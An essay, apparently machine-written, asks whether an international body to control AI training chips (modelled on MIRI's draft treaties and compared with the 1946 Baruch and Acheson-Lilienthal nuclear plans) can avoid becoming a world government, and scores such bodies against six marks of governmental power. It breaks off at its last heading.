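# Whether an international body to slow the AI hardware race can be kept separate from a world government, and what it would have to do

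## What a treaty organisation is, what a world government is, and why AI chips are the target

Under several proposals for slowing the race to build advanced AI, states would agree to limit the specialised chips used to train it and would create an international body to check compliance. Supporters often picture something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Others doubt that such a body could do its job without having the powers of a world government from the start or gaining them over time. The dispute is partly technical, because it depends on how easily outsiders can count chips and tell what they are being used for, and partly about politics and what people mean by "government".

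This issue came up in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong, under Anna Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), an essay on rules of thumb that let people pursue large aims without disregarding one another's concerns. Salamon described two such rules that conflict. One is that companies probably shouldn't build something that most experts give a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The other is to avoid seeking government control of technology, because it may open the way to totalitarianism. Many people find both rules compelling, and Salamon thought AI safety advocates still lacked a good way to follow both.

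One reader replied that there was still time to stop AI without a world government, because building it takes a huge number of chips, which is "costly and noticeable like uranium". Better software could change that, so the reader wanted to put the hardware out of reach soon, with the kind of effort that states put into stopping nuclear proliferation. The reader doubted that states would agree to this before a serious scare, and thought the first one might well kill everybody. Another comment likened the plan to drug prohibition, which pushed growers towards stronger cannabis. A commenter also distinguished a "world government" from an organisation able to bring about "international AGI race de-escalation". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work humans do.) The commenter thought a world government implausible and the organisation necessary for human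 survival, and so wanted to keep them clearly apart.

That is a reason to hope for a distinction between a treaty organisation and a world government, but it doesn't establish that the distinction holds. The distinction could be necessary and still be unachievable, and the comment doesn't include where the line between the two would run.

### Sovereignty, treaty bodies and what lies above them

The line between a treaty organisation and a world government has to do with sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, which is more than the ability to force people. Supreme means that nobody inside the territory ranks higher. Sovereignty also means that other states may not interfere, and the United Nations Charter puts much of this into international law. The parts of sovereignty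 that matter for an agreement on chips are a state's rights to refuse a treaty, to leave one, and to keep foreign inspectors out of its buildings.

A treaty organisation leaves that authority where it is. States create it by agreement, and it holds only the powers they grant. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century theorist of sovereign power, accepted such leagues and called them "profitable for the time they last". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes the line as an early case for doing without a world state. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Trade Organization, along with small secretariats that service a single treaty and informal clubs such as the G7. A body that limited chips would almost certainly have to be of the formal kind,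 with inspectors on its staff. The review leaves open whether a new AI body should decide by consensus or by majority, and who should be able to update its mandate. A body that decides by majority and can update its own mandate can gain considerable authority over its members.

The European Union is a supranational body, meaning that in certain fields its decisions bind member states that voted against them and apply directly to their citizens and companies. Its members have kept sovereignty over defence but given up much of it over trade and, for most of them, currency. They handed over these powers by treaty and can take them back by leaving, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The usual account of this arrangement is that authority can be supreme over some matters in a territory without being supreme over all of them, though philosophers who insist that a state either is sovereign or isn't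 find the arrangement awkward.

World government is harder to define. The sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. The international-relations theorist Alexander Wendt defines a world state in a similar way, as a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence. In 1946, Albert Einstein wanted something similar, a world government with sole control of offensive weapons.

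Other writers define world government differently, and some require more. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, listed four minimum features: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, general disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some form of central leadership. The philosopher John Rawls meant a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. Unlike Falk, Wendt would let states keep their armies, and he does not require a single leader whose word is final. Roughly, all these definitions describe one authority over all states that can make binding law without their consent and enforce it with force of its own.

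According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on world government, Debra Satz thinks the contrast between a system of sovereign states and a centralised world state is too crude, because many arrangements lie in between. Thomas Pogge has proposed one of them, in which central organs hold final, coercive authority in some areas while states keep it in the rest. An agency with final authority over AI data centres and nothing else would fit Pogge's scheme rather well. People could argue about whether to call it a world government, but it is more useful to ask which powers it would hold.

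### Six marks of government

Six powers recur in these definitions, or follow from them, and they can serve as a test.

1. Binding states without their consent. Falk's world government has a legislature for the whole globe. An ordinary treaty binds only the states that join it.
2. Barring exit. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, who in 1713 proposed a federation of European princes, wanted an irrevocable alliance whose members would take up arms against any state that broke it. Hobbes's leagues end when their members tire of them.
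3. Commanding persons directly. A state's authority reaches everyone in its territory. A treaty body usually addresses governments, which then make rules for their own citizens and companies.
4. Taxing. Central governments raise their own revenue, while members can starve a body that lives on their dues.
5. Holding armed force. This is Weber's criterion, and Einstein's.
6. Widening its own remit. For Hobbes, and for the French jurist Jean Bodin before him, sovereign authority extended to every matter in the territory. A treaty body needs its members' agreement before it takes on new business.

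This is only a working test. No court applies it, someone else could reasonably list five marks or eight, and some of the six matter more than others. An agency with an army would alarm most people far more than one that charged a small levy on chip sales. Still, the six marks could serve as limits for a movement to pause AI. One commenter under *Ethical Design Patterns* wanted any such movement to have limits built in, so that if someone crossed one, members would know that others had taken over their cause.

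The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, sets the rules for carrying mail between countries. The UN Security Council, which has fifteen members, is responsible for international peace.

| Mark | Universal Postal Union | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Binds states without consent | Partly: a majority can change postal rules | Yes, apart from five permanent members with a veto |
| Bars exit | No | Partly: the UN Charter has no exit clause |
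| Commands persons directly | No | Partly: it lists individuals for sanctions, which governments carry out |
| Taxes | No: members pay dues | No: UN members pay dues |
| Holds armed force | No | Partly: it can authorise force but must borrow the troops |
| Widens its own remit | No | Partly: it decides what counts as a threat to peace |

If each "partly" counts as a half, the postal union scores half a mark out of six and the Security Council scores three. The exact numbers mean little, but the gap between them is real. The judgments behind each score are also messy, as exit from the postal union shows. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave because it thought the union's rates for delivering foreign parcels were too low. It stayed after the other members agreed to new rates in 2019. The American complaint had force because the United States was free to leave, and a chip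 agreement with the same freedom would give every large member the same leverage.

The UN Security Council has strong formal powers. Its decisions bind every UN member, and in 2001 it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, which critics thought came very close to legislating for the world. The Charter's drafters also expected members to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever signed one. The Charter has no exit clause, but that doesn't seem to stop members from leaving. Indonesia left the UN in 1965 and came back the following year. Few people would call the Council a world government, and the veto is a large part of the reason. The United States and China both have a veto, so an AI body built on the Council's pattern could be quite strict with most of the world but unable to constrain the two states leading the race.

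So a chip body might be separate from a world government to almost any degree. How separate it is depends on how much it has to do, which in turn depends on the hardware.

### Why chips

An AI model like those behind chatbots is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, computers run vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch, so that the output gradually improves. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of them at the same time. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed for video games.

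Each such multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. The H100, a chip released by the American company Nvidia in 2022, can do about 990 trillion FLOPs a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Analysts often express the computing power of other chips in H100-equivalents.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much hardware and electricity. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. Chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If each H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 8,000 years and 30,000 chips a little over three months. At $25,000 each, those 30,000 chips would cost $750 million. At 700 watts each, they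 would draw 21 megawatts, about as much as a small town, not counting cooling. They would also need a building with a grid connection.

The other ingredients of AI are much harder to control. Research ideas spread through papers and people, and a finished model fits on a few hard drives and can be copied like any other file. Chips are physical objects that come from very few places. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced processors (around nine-tenths, by most mid-2020s estimates) for designers such as Nvidia that have no factories. Three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. China is the main exception, but only a partial one. Huawei designs AI chips there and SMIC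 manufactures them, but export controls prevent SMIC from buying ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

Those export controls also show that a country can use the bottlenecks without an international body. *International AI Institutions* gives controls on the chip supply chain as an example of what one country can do on its own. Such controls can slow a rival, but they can't bring about a mutual slowdown, because the country that imposes them keeps building.

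The case for targeting chips has two weaknesses, and both affect how much power a controlling body would need. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, as the commenter who made the uranium comparison conceded. The same chips also do both training and inference, so an inspector who has counted every chip in a building knows the largest training run it could support, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Hardware de-escalation, meaning agreed limits on AI chips and on their use, therefore requires counting the chips and also getting some view of what they are running, which is far more intrusive than counting.

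### Why states race when they would rather not

An international body is needed because governments that fear the outcome of a race also fear what will happen if they lose it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how one project could pull far ahead. Once AI can do AI research, progress may speed up, and the leading project gains more on its rivals the faster that progress is, the longer it lasts, and the less the project depends on outsiders. Forethought cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated burst of progress, after which the leading project might be more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, brings "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the survival of the free world depends on getting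 there ahead of China. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes this passage in order to oppose it.

Racing has its own dangers. An older forum essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, argues that competitors skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* firmly opposes racing, arguing that the economic gains are similar whether states develop AI together or alone, while going alone carries far greater risks of conflict and of losing control of the technology.

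Suppose that is right, and that a government values mutual restraint at 10 and a race between both sides at 3, to use invented numbers. Holding back while the rival races is worth 0. Racing while the rival holds back is worth 8, less than mutual restraint because the danger of an accident remains. Restraint is then the better choice only if the government thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to hold back too. Two governments with these preferences will both race if neither is that sure of the other, even though both would rather stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the players lack information about each other. A body that counted chips and published honest reports might be enough to prevent the race.

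Now suppose Aschenbrenner is right, and a lone lead is worth 12. Racing is then the better choice even for a government that is certain its rival has stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and honest reporting alone cannot solve it, because each side would cheat if it expected to get away with it. To deter cheating, inspectors must catch a breach before the cheat has gained much of a lead, and somebody must then penalise the cheat. That could be the body itself, with force of its own, or the other signatories, who might only need to start building again.

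## The view that a limited treaty body is enough

People who think a treaty organisation is enough argue that it would have to control little. They want to prevent the danger from one product, superintelligence, and building it depends on chips from a handful of factories. An agency with authority over those chips could leave almost everything else alone, including ordinary computers, small AI models and the chatbots people already use. It would be much like the agencies that inspect nuclear sites and chemical plants, which few people would call governments.

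The most detailed version of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky summarised the plan as gathering the expensive chips in a limited number of data centres and using them only under international supervision. He granted that this relies on force, but said that people can foresee and avoid it, as with any law.

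Supporters of this view accept that it holds only for a limited time. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that governments can enforce a ban without putting spyware on every computer if they act soon. As long as building dangerous AI takes a warehouse of rare hardware, an agency can monitor the warehouses. If better methods ever let people build it on home computers, a narrow agency would no longer be enough.

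Miotti (2023) had already drafted a simpler agreement in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its members would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. They would report their own concentrations of hardware but promise only to negotiate in good faith over an agency to check the reports, so no agency would be checking them when the cap began. The ban also covered possessing and using such systems, so members would have had to switch off GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. MIRI's drafts set the same 10^24 limit but ban only new training above it, and they describe in detail an agency to check compliance.

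### MIRI's two designs

The first design is MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the book's website. MIRI explains in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of Congress and others had asked for concrete proposals. MIRI says the text is an illustration written by people who are not policymakers, and that its numbers are guesses.

The proposed treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), made up of a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Every member state has one vote in the Conference, which meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The Conference also elects ten of the Executive Council's fifteen members for two-year terms, spread across the world's regions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats. The Executive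 Council approves inspections and appoints a Director-General to run the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat carries out the agency's work through several divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking their use, controlling research and handling intelligence. Members pay dues based on the UN's scale and can make voluntary contributions for safety research.

Most Executive Council decisions need only a simple majority. Appointing or recalling the Director-General, or exempting an activity from the training limits, takes two-thirds. No member has a veto, not even the five permanent members. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change a limit for the whole membership even if the United States and China both voted against it. Neither country seems likely to ratify a treaty that allows this.

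In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed a second design that avoids the problem. They kept most of the first draft's rules, often word for word, and mainly changed who decides. The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the Secretariat and mostly coordinates inspections that the member states carry out themselves.

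| Question | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | All members, through the Conference and a 15-seat Council | The United States and China, who can add others |
| How does the Council decide? | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Who approves training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP? | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site, both in writing |
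| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A Council majority | Every Council member |
| Who can amend the agreement? | All members, with none objecting | The Council alone |
| Who pays? | All members | Council members |

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for this. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and an agreement that few states control can adapt faster. They also say that the arrangement "centralizes only those few functions which must be centralized". That is broadly true for these two countries, because neither can be outvoted and each keeps its own intelligence effort, with which the Technical Body must share everything it learns.

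But the veto also covers challenge inspections, which need the consent of the whole Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would have to rely on satellites, spies and the inspectors already at declared facilities. Other members can recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore them and adopt its own, which bind everyone. Scher and colleagues describe such revisions in their commentary as needing substantial support from the parties, but the article itself requires only the Council's. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition, and the comparison fits rather well.

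Scher and colleagues at MIRI do not expect states to sign all this at once, and they sketch one of many possible paths, in six stages. The two governments first make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement takes effect only in the fourth. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

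The design has barely changed since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, has the same thresholds and describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries, which makes a wider Council sound less likely than before. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues also starts the Council with two members. The team's other work up to September 2026 was mainly on training thresholds and ways to check what chips are doing.

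### What the body has to do

The two designs ask for much the same work, which comes to ten functions.

1. Set limits on training. Both designs ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance, submit their code, let inspectors see the data and pause if the agency tells them to. Smaller runs need no permission. A lower limit of 10^23 applies to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, because copies of many large models are already public and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. FLOP is something a developer can estimate beforehand.

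2. Register chips and gather them in declared sites. This applies to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips but must house them where inspectors can watch. Each state submits a register within 120 days and updates it every 90. Without one, each side would assume that the other was hiding chips. The cut-off follows from the training limits: by the authors' estimate, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

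3. Watch new production. Otherwise the register would soon be out of date. The agency follows each chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories that it cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, is an awkward case because many states do not recognise it as a country. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips. Their design also lets the Council cap yearly output, because spare capacity would shorten breakout time, meaning how long a state that quit would need to build what the agreement forbids.

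4. Check what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, so the alternative to checking is switching it off. Both designs require exactly that wherever inspectors cannot tell the difference.

5. Receive intelligence and protect whistleblowers. A register covers only what states choose to declare. Neither design gives the agency spies of its own. Scher and colleagues think that would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments already have every reason to watch one another. Members must also offer asylum to people who report violations.

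6. Inspect suspected sites. A state must open a site within 24 hours of the call, up to 20 times a year. If suspicions had no way of being settled, a government that feared cheating might start to cheat as well.

7. Settle disputes. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The deadlines are short so that governments will wait for a ruling before they act alone, which both designs allow as a last resort.

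8. Revise the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, the point where reporting starts, in a little over four years. In a December 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the fall might be as fast as 60-fold a year, which would cut the four years to about fourteen months. Both designs therefore also restrict research that makes training cheaper, which takes the remit beyond hardware.

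9. Preserve permitted uses. Existing models can keep running, and the agency can exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology from the limits. This is also the main reward for joining, since members may not sell AI chips to states outside the agreement without special approval.

10. Lift the restrictions when conditions allow. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. Their suggested conditions include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

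The last of these is the least developed. Neither draft has an article setting out the conditions, and both agreements are of unlimited duration. Under the first, ending the ban on superintelligence would take an amendment that no member opposed, so a single state could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Under the second, either the United States or China could do so. Miotti was more definite, proposing that the future agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. That would be simpler, but it would leave a very large decision to an agency that would also be doing the research.

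The training limit also makes the job harder than the comparison with uranium suggests. The treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that American developers once had to report, and 300 H100s could finish a run that size in about three months. The chips would cost about $9.4 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, and they would draw 210 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an industrial estate. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. Their treaty text gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but their timetable allows two years for the smallest.

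One missed cluster of 300 chips would probably not produce superintelligence, because MIRI set the limit well below the level at which it expects models to become dangerous. That margin shrinks as methods improve, so the power to revise the limits is very important.

Scher and colleagues also assumed that stopping new training was enough, because they judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research just by running. They conceded that if running models could speed up the research, an agreement would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive. Their assumption looks weaker now, because AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. An agency that started work today might have to check what people ask models to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

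### The Director-General's thirty days

The first design gives the Director-General an unusual power. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that states must register, and the boundaries of restricted research, without a vote. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues, who kept the power in their own design, cite an estimate that the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Ordinary progress would take nearly two years to achieve the same reduction. If someone published another such idea, the old limits could become unsafe within days.

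This is still a great deal of power for one official. The draft does not limit the size of an emergency change or bar the Director-General from reissuing it when it expires. A Director-General could cut the training limit tenfold overnight, making previously lawful training runs illegal. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the limits without the agency's permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and members may use force as a last resort to stop that. So one unelected official could, for a month, change the limit beyond which a country might face attack. The head of the IAEA cannot change a state's obligations this way.

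As checks, two-thirds of the Council can recall the Director-General, and in the second design either the United States or China can veto the Technical Body's decisions. But the thirty-day emergency power looks longer than necessary, because under the first design the Council must vote on a proposed change if it has not reached consensus within 24 hours. If the Council can act that fast, an emergency power lasting three or four days would protect against the same danger. MIRI could shorten it without damaging the rest of the design.

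### Scoring the first design

The six marks of government give a rough idea of how far the first design goes.

| Mark | International Superintelligence Agency |
|---|---|
| Binds states without consent | Yes: a majority can tighten the limits, and states that never joined face them too |
| Bars exit | Partly: a state can leave, but must first give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Commands persons directly | Partly: it can order a pause in training and interview researchers, but governments impose the penalties |
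| Taxes | No: members pay dues |
| Holds armed force | Partly: it can recommend force, which only members can use |
| Widens its own remit | Partly: a Council majority can redraw the limits, but changing their purpose needs every member |

If each "partly" counts as half a point, the agency scores three out of six, the same as the UN Security Council and well above the Universal Postal Union's half a point. The agency gets a full point on the first line because, in practice, a country outside the agreement that assembled a large cluster and began training would risk sanctions and perhaps an air strike. A lawyer might object that a treaty can't place legal duties on a state that has not signed it. Scoring that line as "partly" would lower the total to two and a half.

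A state that wants to leave the treaty must give twelve months' notice and spend that time helping the agency confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. After leaving, it can face the same forcible measures as any other state outside the treaty. The United Kingdom recovered the powers it had handed over when it left the European Union, but a state that left this treaty would still be subject to its limits. Scher and colleagues admit that such exit terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, but they kept the clause, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

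MIRI could fairly reply that the score counts kinds of power without measuring how widely they apply. The Security Council can take up almost anything it regards as a threat to peace, while the ISIA would have no say over borders, budgets, policing or trade in anything but chips and chipmaking tools. This difference in scope is real, and it is what people usually mean when they call such a body limited. But the case for this design then depends on the remit staying narrow, because the ISIA's powers are already considerable.

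The second design would score differently depending on the country. Neither the United States nor China could be bound by a new rule it opposed. For every other country, the Council could tighten the limits and rewrite the agreement, so the last mark would change from "partly" to "yes".

### The reply on authoritarianism

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global machinery needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that centralised chips, monitored training and tracked researchers could all be useful to an authoritarian government.

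Their main answer is that letting the race continue would be worse. They expect that a private company, perhaps working with a government, would then build superintelligence with little public oversight. One to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and nobody might ever be able to take that control from them. A halt would prevent this and give societies time to set up better institutions. They add that the US government already has many of the necessary powers, since it inspects nuclear sites, controls exports, conducts surveillance and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. Where its powers had to grow, shared international control, narrow mandates and openness could limit abuse.

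On the book's website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues more simply that governments can already ban dangerous technologies, as they did with chemical weapons. It calls one more ban "a drop in the bucket" that would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear treaties did.

The argument from precedent works well for the ban, because forbidding companies to train models above a certain size is an ordinary kind of regulation, and plenty of free countries have stricter rules on drugs or explosives. It works less well for supervising every large cluster of AI chips. Businesses and individuals use services that run on these chips every day, whereas most people never deal with a uranium enrichment plant, so whoever can switch the chips off has leverage over them. Nuclear inspectors never had a remote off switch, but the second design allows for hardware that would let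 the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The Council's only two members, the United States and China, could together shut down another country's AI services.

The comparison with the race is stronger, and it has some independent support from Forethought. Its researchers argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, because the project's board would by default have the final say over how its systems behave and over the more powerful systems those go on to build. Someone who expects this should fear the race much more than a chip agency with published rules and several governments watching it.

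However, Forethought's argument depends on people knowing how to make such systems obey. MIRI thinks they probably won't, and that superintelligence built now would kill its makers along with everyone else. If that is right, the handful of all-powerful executives would never rule anyone. MIRI can still correctly say that extinction is worse than tyranny, but then its reply rests on the risk of extinction and has little to do with authoritarianism. The reply is most persuasive to people who think alignment is solvable and also expect one project to pull far ahead. Those who expect several companies and countries to stay roughly level have less reason to accept it, because power would remain divided.

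Scher and colleagues' second design is gentler towards individuals than their first, but it protects smaller countries less. The first draft allowed the agency to monitor the whereabouts of some AI researchers as well as their employment. The second mentions only employment, and it lets a researcher's own government sit in on interviews. But it also removes the rule that every member must accept an amendment, which was the best protection smaller countries had. Giving two rival governments vetoes is a decent safeguard against either one using the agency to dominate the other, but a much weaker one against a deal between the two at everyone else's expense.

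A halt also only postpones the problem of who controls superintelligence. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues list for lifting the restrictions is the creation of a single, globally monitored project that would proceed with due caution. If that project succeeded, the people in charge of it would hold the concentrated power that the agreement was meant to keep out of private hands. They would presumably be under better oversight by then, but neither draft includes rules for choosing or removing them.

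## The view that the job needs the powers of a government

Any state can defy a treaty organisation or leave it. With most treaties the rest of the world can tolerate this, because the harm is small, such as late parcels when a country leaves the postal union. But if a country leaves a ban on a technology that could kill everyone, the countries that kept the ban may die too. People who start from this point often conclude that the controlling body must be able to stop any state, including the strongest, with or without its consent, and that a body with this power is a government even if its founders call it something else.

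In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, Guerreschi wants to revive the United States' 1946 proposal for nuclear energy, which is probably the closest any great power has come to asking for such a body. The proposal's two versions gave the body quite different powers.

### Owning the dangerous plants

Five consultants to the State Department wrote the first version. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, and Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, who chaired the committee above it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first looked for a way to police a ban on bombs with inspectors, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone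 would not work.

Their main reason was that making nuclear power and making a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to judge what its operators meant to do with the output. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Able people would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. And as long as each country ran its own plants, fear of its neighbours would give it a reason to cheat.

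So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb-grade material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work and running small research reactors and some power stations. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, so nobody would need to guess at the owner's motives to identify a violation.

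The Authority would have had almost no force. Barnard and colleagues thought a UN guard at its plants could be little more than a token. They relied on spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized the ones on its soil, other countries would have similar ones. If the Authority suspected a secret site, it would take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the state to let inspectors in. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports that the consultants expected a country that seized a plant to need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs. Other countries could use that year to go to war. Lilienthal granted that the scheme was only a warning device, and argued that absolute security was unattainable.

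Some of this reasoning carries over to chips. MIRI's draft treaties take the same approach when they forbid large clusters outside declared sites, because an undeclared cluster is then a breach whatever it is running. Inside a declared site, however, inspectors would again have to judge what a lawful machine is doing, which the consultants thought hopeless. MIRI does not ask for a strict equivalent of the consultants' plan, which would be an agency that owned every large cluster in the world and rented out time on it.

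The consultants tried hard to keep the Authority's remit narrow, but they could do so only because they assumed that nobody could easily turn "denatured" nuclear fuel into a bomb. They thought that power stations burning this fuel, which would supply about half of all nuclear power, could stay in national hands. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. That is a little strong for uranium, which a plant can dilute until it is useless for bombs, but broadly right for plutonium. Prospectors also later found uranium where nobody in 1946 had expected it. An Authority set up on the consultants' terms would therefore have had to run or closely police far more than they planned, even if nobody had sought wider powers for it. The same could happen to a chip agency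 if training methods improved faster than its founders assumed.

### Punishment without a veto

President Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who thought a warning device was not enough. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept international management of the dangerous plants but left more room for private mining. Baruch also proposed penalties for any country that held a bomb, separated bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants, obstructed its work or ran dangerous projects without its licence. He suggested that individuals could be liable too, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, then under way.

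The permanent members of the Security Council would have no veto over these punishments. Baruch opposed a veto because he thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debates. Only a year earlier, the United States had insisted on the veto because, as Wu recounts, the administration would not let anyone order American troops into action without American consent.

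Acheson, Lilienthal and their groups unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. Zaidi and Dafoe are also doubtful, and call the veto "probably strategically worthless" in this setting. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war. Countries could go to war without a vote, and a vote would not make them fight if they were unwilling.

A veto over inspections is different, because blocking an inspector can keep a breach hidden. The United Nations (1946) papers from the Commission include a clause, proposed by Mexico, under which no government could use a veto to obstruct inspection. That clause is better than the rule in MIRI's second design, which keeps a veto over inspections for the United States and China.

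The six marks of government separate the two American versions quite clearly.

| Mark | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Binds states without consent | Partly: it leaves open which decisions need states' approval | Yes: no state could veto its own punishment |
| Bars exit | No: it plans for a state that breaks away | Partly: taking back a plant would be an offence |
| Commands persons directly | No: licences would go through governments | Partly: individuals could face trial |
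| Taxes | Partly: it could earn money from sales and leases | Partly: it could earn money from leases |
| Holds armed force | No: at most a token guard | Partly: members would supply the force |
| Widens its own remit | Partly: it would help redraw the line between safe and dangerous work | Partly: the same |

The Acheson-Lilienthal report scores one and a half. The Baruch Plan scores three and a half, slightly more than the Security Council or MIRI's first design. But the test misses something important, because none of the six marks is about owning an industry. The Authority would have had more economic power than any international body before or since, and a government that controls a country's energy supply has a lot of power even without an army.

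Baruch denied that any of this took away sovereignty. He said in October 1946 that every treaty limits sovereignty a little, and that freedom to make such treaties is part of what sovereignty means. Wu notes that Baruch left out the right to withdraw, which is also part of sovereignty. That right is the main difficulty, because the body is only useful if it still works when a state that agreed to join changes its mind.

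### Why the talks failed

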